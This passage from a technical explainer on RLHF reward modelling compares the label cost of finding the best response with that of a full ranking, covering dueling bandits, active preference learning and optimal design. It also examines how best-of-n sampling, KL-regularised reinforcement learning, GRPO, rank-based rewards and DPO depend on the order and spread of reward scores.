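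For a fixed chance of error, finding an approximate ranking takes roughly $\log n$ times as many comparisons as finding an approximate winner. If both must have a chance of error of only $1/n$, the difference nearly disappears. With a tolerance of one percentage point, any order of the four losers in the table would be acceptable. The figure of 40,000 is for an exact ranking, which few developers would want.

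### Noisy maximum and noisy sorting

Ranking can take more comparisons than finding the best item even when near ties are no harder to judge than other pairs. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) assumes that every comparison is correct with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the items are. Finding the maximum of $n$ items then takes on the order of $n \log(1/Q)$ comparisons, and sorting them takes on the order of $n \log(n/Q)$, where $Q$ is the allowed chance of a wrong final answer.

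Feige and colleagues find the maximum with a tournament that resembles the basketball play-offs. Each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Later rounds have fewer pairs, so the longer matches add few games. Sixteen teams play 37 games, and the total for $n$ teams stays below $3n$. Multiplying the games in each round by a factor proportional to $\log(1/Q)$ reduces the chance of error to $Q$. The total is then on the order of $n \log(1/Q)$, compared with $n \log(n/Q)$ for the simpler method of repeating every comparison until its chance of error is below $Q/n$.

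The tournament works because only the best team's matches have to come out right. A mistake between two weaker teams doesn't change the winner. In sorting, a mistake between any two neighbours makes the ranking wrong, so each neighbouring pair has to be ordered more reliably as the list grows.

This difference matters little for short lists. With 16 responses and a 5% chance of error, $\log(n/Q)$ is only 1.9 times $\log(1/Q)$. Ranking needs thousands of times more comparisons than finding the best response only when some responses are so nearly equal that labellers struggle to tell them apart, a case Feige and colleagues exclude by assumption.

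With noiseless labels from a gold reward model, a near tie takes only one comparison to settle. Finding the best of 16 responses then takes 15 comparisons, and sorting them takes at least 45. Simulations that use these labels will therefore understate how much less labelling people would have to do if they looked only for the best response.

The tournament also depends on choosing each comparison after seeing earlier results. In *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study the case where all pairs are fixed in advance and every comparison has the same chance of error. Finding the maximum and sorting then both take on the order of $n^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The best and second-best items have the same chance of beating any third item, so only a direct comparison can separate them. Nobody knows beforehand which pair that is, so the plan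 has to include every pair.

Real comparisons are more informative, because a much better response also wins more often against other responses. According to Heckel and colleagues, if pairs are chosen at random and items are ranked by number of wins, finding the top $k$ of $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n / \Delta_k^2$ comparisons, where $\Delta_k$ is the gap in win rate between items $k$ and $k+1$. For the list with a clear winner, the relevant gap is still large for finding the best response but tiny for recovering the full order. Seeking only the best response therefore keeps much of its reduction in comparisons on that list, even when the dataset is fixed in advance.

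### When preferences form a cycle

Dueling bandits are bandit problems in which each trial compares two options. Unlike ratings, these comparisons may not identify a best option. If labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time, then every response loses to one of the others.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others more than half the time, and this example has none. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of winning against the others. A averages 65%, C 50% and B 35%, so A is the Borda winner. The Borda order also ranks C above B, even though labellers prefer B to C when comparing the two directly.

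In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) favour the Borda winner because it always exists, whereas a web search dataset in their experiments had no Condorcet winner. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it can be a weak choice. In their example, one option beats every other 51% of the time, while another loses to it 51% of the time but always beats the rest. With five options in total, these two have Borda scores of 51% and 87%. A small error in estimating the 51% would also change the Condorcet winner, but not the Borda winner.

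Ordinary best-arm methods can find the Borda winner if each comparison of a response with a random opponent is treated as one trial of that response. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the preferences, this approach uses close to the fewest comparisons possible. The number needed again scales with the sum of inverse squared gaps, now between Borda scores. A Borda winner always exists, but it depends on which responses are in the list, since a response can gain from the presence of opponents it beats easily. A reward model's ranking can depend on the list in the same way, because hidden disagreement between labellers can make the Bradley-Terry loss order responses by Borda score.

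Using the Bradley-Terry model excludes cyclic preferences but does little to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Heckel and colleagues prove that the reduction is at most a logarithmic factor, provided no comparison has a nearly certain outcome. In a simulation with ten items, they replaced some of the model's win probabilities with random numbers. Their method, which ranks items by Borda score, still succeeded, while two algorithms that rely on the model's structure failed far more often.

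### From a labelled list to a reward model

Best-arm identification only picks an option, whereas a reward model has to score unlabelled responses to unseen prompts. Suppose labellers found the best of five responses for each of 33,000 prompts, as many as OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. At 19 trials per prompt, the figure for a clear winner before allowing for noise, this would take about 630,000 trials. It would produce a list of 33,000 good responses but no scores for new ones.

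Scheid and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, which could come from a language model with its last layer removed. A comparison on one prompt then helps to estimate weights that apply to every prompt. Their bounds on regret depend on the number of features and comparisons, not on the number of possible responses. They define regret by the prompt on which the chosen response falls furthest short of the best one, so doing well on most prompts is not enough. But the guarantee relies on the features capturing what makes a response good, and more comparisons can't make up for features that are missing.

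Under this assumption, a comparison that includes a worse response can be more useful than one between the best responses. Scheid and colleagues give an example in which two optimal responses have nearly the same features, so comparing them reveals little about the weights. Comparing either one with a worse response that has different features reveals more.

Bandit theory also assumes that every trial is independent, so that mistakes average out. Asking many labellers reduces random error, but not a bias they share. If most of them favour long answers, further comparisons will only make the preference for length look more certain.

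Another difference is that the list changes as reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new responses. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, regard reward models' errors on such responses as a basic weakness and propose doing without a reward model. Their algorithm finds the best policy directly from comparisons of the policy's behaviour, but it keeps separate counts for every situation and every pair of actions. For a language model, each possible beginning of a response is a different situation, so the method would need too many counts to run in this form.

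Zhang and colleagues also show that the best policy can lose most single comparisons. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with 10% probability and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The risky action averages 1.81 but loses nine comparisons out of ten. They therefore ask people to compare the average quality of whole batches. With batches of 20, the risky action wins 88% of the time.

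Finally, data collected to identify a winner efficiently may be poor training data. For responses A to E, an efficient method would devote most of its trials to A and B and collect little about C, D and E, which is enough to choose from this list. But a reward model trained on such data would have few examples of bad responses to learn from, although it has to recognise bad responses to new prompts. Aiming for an exact ranking creates the opposite problem on the list with a clear winner, because nearly all the labelling would go into four mediocre responses of almost equal quality.

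## Choosing which responses to compare

Labels cost money, so a developer with 100,000 pairs of responses may be able to label only 5,000 of them. According to Scheid and colleagues, developers usually sample several responses to each prompt and pick two of them at random for labelling. Active preference learning instead uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pairs. Which pairs it should choose depends on whether the goal is to identify the best response or to rank all responses well.

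Take responses A to E again. Suppose a reward model estimates their rewards correctly, at 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, but some of the gaps are still uncertain. Earlier labels have established that C is worse than B and better than D. Three pairs are available for the next label:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| D and E | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
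| A and B | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Comparing A with E would teach the model the most about the reward function, because the gap between them has the widest range. But A is better than E anywhere in that range, so the label would not change the ranking. Comparing D with E is most useful for the ranking, because their range extends furthest past zero. The best response can only be A or B, so a developer who only needs to identify the best response should compare those two.

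### Learning the whole reward function

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements before taking any of them, a field called optimal design. Its application to preferences usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A comparison then gives information about the features in which the two responses differ. If $z_i$ is the difference in features for pair $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the share of the labels that goes to that pair, the information collected is

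$$V = \sum_i \pi_i\, z_i z_i^{\top}$$

The remaining uncertainty about the gap in a pair with difference $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{z^{\top} V^{-1} z}$. A D-optimal design chooses the shares that maximize the determinant of $V$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that these shares also minimize the largest uncertainty about any single pair. Because $V$ does not depend on the labellers' answers, a developer can compute the shares in advance and send out all the pairs at once.

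Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) use this method to learn rankings in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They start with many questions, each with a list of answers, and aim to minimize the number of misordered pairs across all the lists, a goal they distinguish from best-arm identification. Their algorithm computes the optimal share of labels for each list and samples lists accordingly. Labellers rate or rank the answers in the sampled lists, and the algorithm then estimates the weights and sorts every list by estimated reward. At most $d(d+1)/2$ lists need labels, however many there are.

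One of the paper's examples shows how inefficient random selection can be. Each question has two answers, which labellers rate separately. The first answer has only feature 1, except in one question where it has only feature 2, and the second answer always has only feature 3. With 1,000 questions, random selection picks the exceptional one 0.1% of the time, while the optimal design picks it half the time, so random selection needs 500 times as many labels to learn the weight of feature 2 equally well. Few real datasets are so lopsided, but the method also led to fewer misordered pairs than the alternatives in the paper's experiments.

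Scheid and colleagues aim for low simple regret on the worst prompt rather than a good ranking. In their main setting, the developer has all the prompts and responses from the start and must choose $T$ pairs before seeing any labels. They choose the pairs using an approximately optimal design and prove that the regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

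This rate is a poor guide to how many labels a real project needs. With 1,000 features, the theorem applies only when there are at least a million comparisons. At a million, the upper bound on expected regret is about 87 and the lower bound is about 0.002, while the paper's assumptions already limit regret to 2. The argument for the method depends on these bounds, not on a measured reduction in labels compared with random selection.

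The two papers have different objectives, but their methods select nearly the same responses for labeling. If each list has two responses and both methods start from the same pairs, they maximize essentially the same determinant. Each paper bounds its own kind of loss by bounding the error in the estimated rewards, so the objective affects the guarantee much more than it affects which responses are labeled.

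Longer lists make the design harder to compute, since a hundred responses can form 3.9 million groups of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) considers a random selection of the groups at each step of the optimization instead of searching them all.

### Settling the order of every pair

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these designs waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. They aim to predict the better response in every pair. They also object to simple regret, because a reward model could identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order.

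Their simpler algorithm scores each pair by its remaining uncertainty, $w - |\hat{g}|$, where $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gap and $w$ is half the width of its plausible range. The score is how far the range extends past zero. In the table above, it is −0.6 for A and E, 0.1 for D and E, and 0.05 for A and B. The algorithm labels the pair with the highest score, updates the estimates, and repeats.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each of which depends on a separate feature. The gap is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. Always labelling the pair with the widest range takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps returning to the pairs with a gap of 1, while their rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200, before constants and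 logarithmic factors.

Half of those 200 labels go to the close pair. If that pair's gap is 0.01, the formula gives 10,100 labels, 99% of them for that pair. Those labels are wasted if the pair is mediocre and only the best response matters, as with the nearly equal losers in the list with a clear winner.

Learning a full reward model also requires extra labels. Zhao and Jun's second algorithm, which has the stronger guarantee, chooses pairs based on earlier answers, but the guarantee for the final model requires data whose selection did not depend on those answers. After the main rounds, the algorithm therefore collects new labels for every pair it has chosen. According to the paper, standard methods for finding a single best option do not need this step.

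For their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward on features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Over 50 runs, with labels collected in batches of 50, their simpler algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then fell behind, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and nearly caught up. The paper reports accuracy at a given number of labels, so these gains do not translate directly into a percentage reduction in the number of labels needed.

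The researchers also tested whether better ordering leads to better choices. Each reward model selected one of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the selections. The results favoured their algorithm over all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero. Labels collected to order pairs can therefore also help find the best response, though this test did not include a method that aimed only to do that.

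### Settling only the best response

Decision theory values a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, apply this to recommending products. The system shows the user a set $S$, the user picks a favourite, and the system then recommends whatever has the highest expected reward. The expected value of information is

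$$\mathrm{EVOI}(S) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \text{ chosen})\, \max_{y'} \mathbb{E}\big[r(y') \mid y \text{ chosen}\big] \;-\; \max_{y'} \mathbb{E}\big[r(y')\big]$$

If the system would make the same recommendation whatever the user answers, the question has no value, even if the answer reveals a lot about the user's tastes.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops. Half the users care only about speed and half only about battery life. One laptop scores 1 for speed and 0.05 for battery life, another has those scores reversed, and the remaining two score 0.5 on one quality and 0.6 on the other. If the system doesn't know what the user cares about, it should recommend one of the remaining two, for an expected reward of 0.55. A single comparison reveals the user's preference and raises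 the expected reward to 1.0, a gain of 0.45.

Any two of these laptops would reveal the user's type, but some pairs are better to offer than others. A user who chooses between the two moderate laptops gets 0.6, and one who chooses between the two extreme laptops gets 1.0. Viappiani and Boutilier's main theorem is that the best set to offer is also a best question to ask. If we replace each option in any question with the item the system would recommend after the user chose that option, a user who picks freely from the new set does at least as well as one who answers the old question and accepts the recommendation. The best set to offer is therefore at least as valuable as any question.

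The theorem suggests comparing responses that would each be best under a different plausible view of what people want. The responses that currently look best may be too similar for this. In simulations with 187 student flats, one method had users choose among the three flats that individually looked best. Worst-case regret fell no faster than with random questions for the first 35 rounds, and the method took 50 rounds to guarantee that it had found the best flat. Methods that selected the three flats as a set took about 35 rounds. They had found the best flat after about 25, but needed about ten more to guarantee that it was the best.

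With two flats per question and a probabilistic model of the user, the best methods found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. Finding it without the flats' features would take 186 error-free comparisons. The theorem also makes good questions much easier to compute. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011) gives times of two weeks for an exact search by value of information among 506 items and 0.05 seconds for a heuristic based on the proof's replacement step.

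Noisy answers weaken the approach. The theorem covers only the next question, and under Bradley-Terry noise it holds only approximately. For pairs, the best set to offer can be worth up to 0.28 less in reward than the best question. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, with five items and this noise, the best question was worth only 0.02, so a bound of 0.28 guaranteed little. Five of the ten possible pairs were worth nothing, because no single answer would have changed the recommendation. A hundred answers might have changed it, but a rule based only on the next question's value cannot account for this.

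### From the best response to the best policy

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to policies, in a method called IDRL. In the paper's introductory example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of the four it would need to learn the whole reward function.

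The method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It samples several of them and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain, and selects the question expected to reveal the most about that difference. An answer can be informative without immediately changing the choice of policy, which avoids the problem of questions seeming worthless when each is judged on its own.

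In the clearest test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. The table gives the final policy's regret (lower is better) after 20 ratings.

| How the method chose clips | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
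| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With the same number of ratings, IDRL cut regret by about 80% for the swimmer and 85% for the ant compared with random selection. Trying to learn the whole reward function did no better than random selection, because it used ratings on parts of the corridor that did not yet matter to the policy. The better policies did not require a more accurate reward model overall, which is direct evidence that the two goals can need different labels.

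The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than learning the whole reward function. On eight standard movement tasks, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks.

### When the policy changes

The main objection to collecting labels only to identify the best response is that they may be of little use for judging a later policy's responses. Labels that settle a choice between A and B show how people value the few ways in which A and B differ, but after more training the policy may produce responses that differ in other ways. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL, which is designed to find a good policy in one environment, might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes. They suggest choosing questions that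 lead to good policies across many environments.

The usual reply is to collect labels repeatedly as the policy changes, and IDRL's results support this. In the corridor, it first requested labels for clips near the starting position, then for clips from other areas as the robot learned to move. In the table, updating the candidate policies 20 times instead of once reduced the swimmer's regret from 7.6 to 2.4 with no extra ratings. It also doubled the computing time from about 20 hours to about 40, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

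A simulated expert answers at once, but human labellers work in batches, so Scheid and colleagues consider it more realistic to choose a batch, wait for all its labels and then choose the next. They also prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and may be of any kind, no method can ensure that the regret on the worst prompt approaches zero as labels accumulate. For instance, if responses to the first thousand prompts differed only in tone and responses to the next prompt differed only in accuracy, the earlier labels would not help with the new prompt.

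Zhao and Jun's test with eight responses per prompt gives some evidence about new responses, because the responses came from Qwen2.5, which was released after the dataset that supplied the labels. But Zhao and Jun did not train a policy against the resulting reward models, and the paper does not establish how the reward models' accuracy affects the trained language model. Repeated collection is also impossible for people who publish a preference dataset once for others to use. They cannot know which policies others will train on it, so they have more reason to cover the whole reward function than a developer who can buy new labels later.

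## What best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning take from the scores

Best-of-n sampling picks the same response if every score doubles, so a reward model used only for best-of-n sampling does not need accurate gaps between scores. Other optimizers can produce a different policy after the same change. The right objective for a reward model therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

The table shows how three changes to one prompt's scores affect the output. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The last row assumes that the reward model labels the better response in each pair and that DPO then trains on those labels.

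| Optimizer | Add a constant to every score | Multiply every score by a positive constant | Change the gaps but keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Same | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same | Different | Different |
| GRPO, two responses per prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| GRPO, more than two responses | Same | Same | Different |
| DPO on labelled pairs | Same | Same | Same |

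### Best-of-n sampling

Razin and colleagues prove that ordering all responses correctly makes a reward model optimal for best-of-n sampling. How much of that order matters depends on n.

Let a response's quantile $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. If the policy almost never repeats itself and no scores are tied, a random response is equally likely to have any quantile from 0 to 1. The highest of n responses has a quantile below $u$ only if all n do, which happens with probability $u^n$. The derivative gives the density of the chosen response's quantile:

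$$p(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

Best-of-n sampling chooses a response from the proxy's top tenth with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 19% for n = 2, 81% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 64.

In best-of-n sampling, the order within the lower half of the responses matters only if all n samples fall there. The chance of this is 25% for n = 2, but one in 65,536 for n = 16. Best-of-2 therefore uses the whole ranking, while best-of-16 hardly ever uses the order of the poor responses, though it still relies on the reward model to score them below good ones.

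The average of $u$ under this density is $n/(n+1)$, which is 67% for n = 2 and 94% for n = 16. This is also the win rate, the chance that the chosen response scores higher than a new one from the original policy, because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best and n of them are best-of-n candidates.

The same density shows how far best-of-n moves the policy. Each response's probability changes by a factor of $n\,u^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of this factor is the KL divergence:

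$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0.19 for n = 2 and 1.84 for n = 16. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 when Gao and colleagues sampled 60,000 responses per prompt.

Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated this formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that this formula and the one for the win rate are only upper bounds. Both overstate the true values when the policy often repeats a response. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. If a policy produces responses A to E equally often, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.48 and a win rate of 89%, counting ties as half a win, while the formulas give 1.84 and 94%.

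The formulas are accurate for long, varied responses, but not for answers to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Comparisons that used the KL formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved the policy, which made best-of-n look less efficient than it was.

Beirami and colleagues also show that any policy's win rate against the original policy is the average quantile of its responses. Win rate therefore depends only on the order of the true rewards, whatever the optimizer, while average reward also depends on the gaps between them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, although it is suboptimal for expected reward. The paper argues that win rate is often the more natural goal.

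Choosing n, however, requires knowing how much a larger sample would raise the best score. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) estimate this from a small sample by fitting a normal curve to the highest scores. If all the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, going from 4 responses to 16 raises the expected best score by about $0.74\sigma$. A prompt whose scores vary widely should therefore get more samples than one whose scores are nearly equal, but the order of the responses doesn't show how widely the scores vary.

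Some systems instead keep sampling until a response scores above a threshold. Even adding the same constant to every score then changes the result. If a tenth of responses pass, this method takes ten samples on average, and Beirami and colleagues' formulas give a win rate of 95% and a KL divergence of 2.3. Best-of-19 has the same win rate and a lower divergence, about 2.0, but takes nearly twice as many samples.

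### Exponential weighting in reinforcement learning

Because the optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, the ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by a factor that depends on the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the original policy produces A to E equally often, with an average true reward of 0.52. If the scores equal the true rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy gives A 30% of the time, with an average true reward of 0.66 and a KL divergence of 0.07. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises A's probability to 73%, the average true reward to 0.97 and the divergence to 1.00. Best-of-n sampling gives the same result in both cases.

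Rescaling all the scores by the same factor is easy to correct, because dividing them by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Without a KL penalty, rescaling may not matter at all. Gao and colleagues expected it to make little difference to their reinforcement learning runs, since Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, adjusts for the overall size of the loss.

Uneven errors in the gaps between scores are harder to fix. If a reward model gives A a score of 3.0 and scores the other responses correctly, the order is still right, but A's probability rises from 30% to 76%. No single value of $\beta$ would restore the original probabilities of all five responses.

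Best-of-n sampling is closely related to this method because its density $n\,u^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which is exponential weighting with $\log u$ as the score and $1/(n-1)$ as $\beta$. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) uses this relationship to train a policy that imitates best-of-n without drawing n responses each time. The training objective uses quantiles instead of raw scores, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning therefore does not need accurate gaps between scores if a developer first transforms them this way.

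### GRPO and rank-based rewards

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and turns their scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to a prompt's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order matters. They also show that GRPO's normalization and its version of the KL penalty lead to a final policy different from the one exponential weighting produces.

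In larger groups, GRPO uses the relative sizes of the gaps. The table gives the advantages for a group that contains each of A to E once.

| Scores | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1.24 | 0.98 | −0.05 | −0.83 | −1.34 |
| True rewards, but A scores 3.0 | 1.92 | −0.02 | −0.39 | −0.66 | −0.85 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Overstating A's lead turns B's advantage slightly negative, so training stops favouring a response worth 0.9.

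Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts, an effect that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates its size for answers graded only as right or wrong. If a policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, GRPO weights an improvement by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when it is 1% or 99%. The extra weight can be useful. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a 7-billion-parameter model on a hard set of mathematics problems but made little difference on a set the model had mostly solved.

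Several 2026 papers go further and discard the gaps between scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks from 2 down to −2, as in the last row of the table. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction-following, with eight responses per prompt. In summarization and chat, their method reached GRPO's best validation score in about half as many training steps. When GPT-5 judged the two methods' responses at matching steps, it preferred the rank-based policy up to about 60% of the time. By the end of training, at the middle of three sampling temperatures, the win rate was between 50% and 58%.

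Discarding the gaps may not explain all of this improvement. Choi and colleagues calculate that the average squared size of the random part of the update is $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$ times that in GRPO, where $G$ is the group size, or about 1.7 times for eight responses. They also found that the policy moved away from its starting point faster. A comparison at the same number of steps therefore partly reflects the difference in update size.

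Evenly spaced ranks also require the reward model to get the whole order right. In the earlier list, the clear winner is worth 1.0 and the four losers are worth 0.50 to 0.47. GRPO gives the losers similar advantages, between −0.43 and −0.57. Ranks give them 1, 0, −1 and −2, so training strongly favours the best loser over the worst, although they differ by only 0.03. If the reward model cannot reliably order such close responses, the policy learns from noise.

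Rank-based rewards have other side effects. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that a valid answer can get a negative advantage just because the rest of its group is better. For tasks with checkable answers, the paper therefore uses ranks only as a limited adjustment to the correctness score. The ranks in a group also always have the same total, so their average cannot rise as the policy improves, and developers need another measure to track its progress. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still responds to such rewards, such as each response's win rate within its group.

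*RankBuffer* (2026) provides some reference outside the group by ranking new responses against stored responses to the same prompt. It still converts each response's position within the new group into an evenly spaced reward from −1 to 1, which GRPO then normalizes. *ODRPO* (2026) similarly treats judges' whole-number ratings as ordered levels, so that an outlying rating cannot distort the advantages. This improved results in GRPO settings by a relative 1.2% to 2.5%.

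### What survives in DPO's labels

DPO's labels record only which response scored higher, so A and E (a gap of 1.0) produce the same kind of label as A and B (a gap of 0.1). If the developer always pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the order of the responses in between has no effect either.

The labels could preserve the gaps in score if the developer drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A would then beat E 73% of the time and B 52% of the time. With enough of these labels, DPO would recover the exponential weighting that the gaps imply. With deterministic labels, the gap between the probabilities DPO gives two responses depends mainly on when training stops. The same is true of the gap between their scores from a reward model trained on noiseless labels.

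Random labels have a cost, however. Gao and colleagues tried them for training proxy reward models and got noisier results.

### Score spread and the speed of training

Exponential weighting describes the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it ran to completion. In practice developers stop much earlier, so it also matters how fast the policy improves. Razin and colleagues show that this depends on the score spread, the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy produces:

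$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))^2\big]$$

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the average score with respect to a response's logit is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[\hat r(y')]\big)$$

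A response's slope is close to zero if its score is near the average or if the policy rarely produces it. When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, every slope is small and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, so the slopes cannot grow quickly once training starts. For policies that generate text one token at a time, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or true, by a given amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average spread over the training prompts at the start. Reducing the spread a thousandfold raises this bound only tenfold, and the bound gives only a minimum time.

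A perfect ranking does not prevent this problem. For the simplified policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that orders every response correctly but gives scores so close together that training takes arbitrarily long. They also construct one that gives a single good response a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, mostly in the wrong order. With five responses, its pairwise accuracy can be as low as 40%, the same as Model 1's in the earlier example. Training with this model is fast if the policy already produces the good response reasonably often, because the time needed grows at most in proportion to one over that response's initial probability.

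For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxies, varying the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. To get a perfectly accurate model with low spread, they multiplied the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. They then put all the models on a common overall scale. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the true reward.

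| Reward model | Score spread | Pairwise accuracy on the policy's responses | Pairwise accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers used each model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. Training on the shrunken true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy did better than the unmodified true reward. Exactly calibrated utilities were not the fastest training signal at first because the policy's responses differed little in true reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled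 off sooner and could reverse. Accurate models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with score spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. It correlated at 0.94 with an average of spread and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one with deliberately low spread. In three other settings, with a smaller policy, different initial training or another true reward, the correlation with spread was only 0.26 to 0.41.

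Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem. It increases the spread, but it also amplifies the noise in slopes estimated from a few sampled responses, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. The shrunken reward is a special case because its scores are too small only on some prompts. RLOO does not correct for this, but GRPO largely would, because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. The slow training in this experiment therefore depends partly on the choice of optimizer.

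The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose responses X and Y are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to X and another only to Y. If a policy often produces X but almost never Y, the second model's scores are nearly constant, so training with it is slow. A policy that often produces Y but almost never X would learn faster from the second model.

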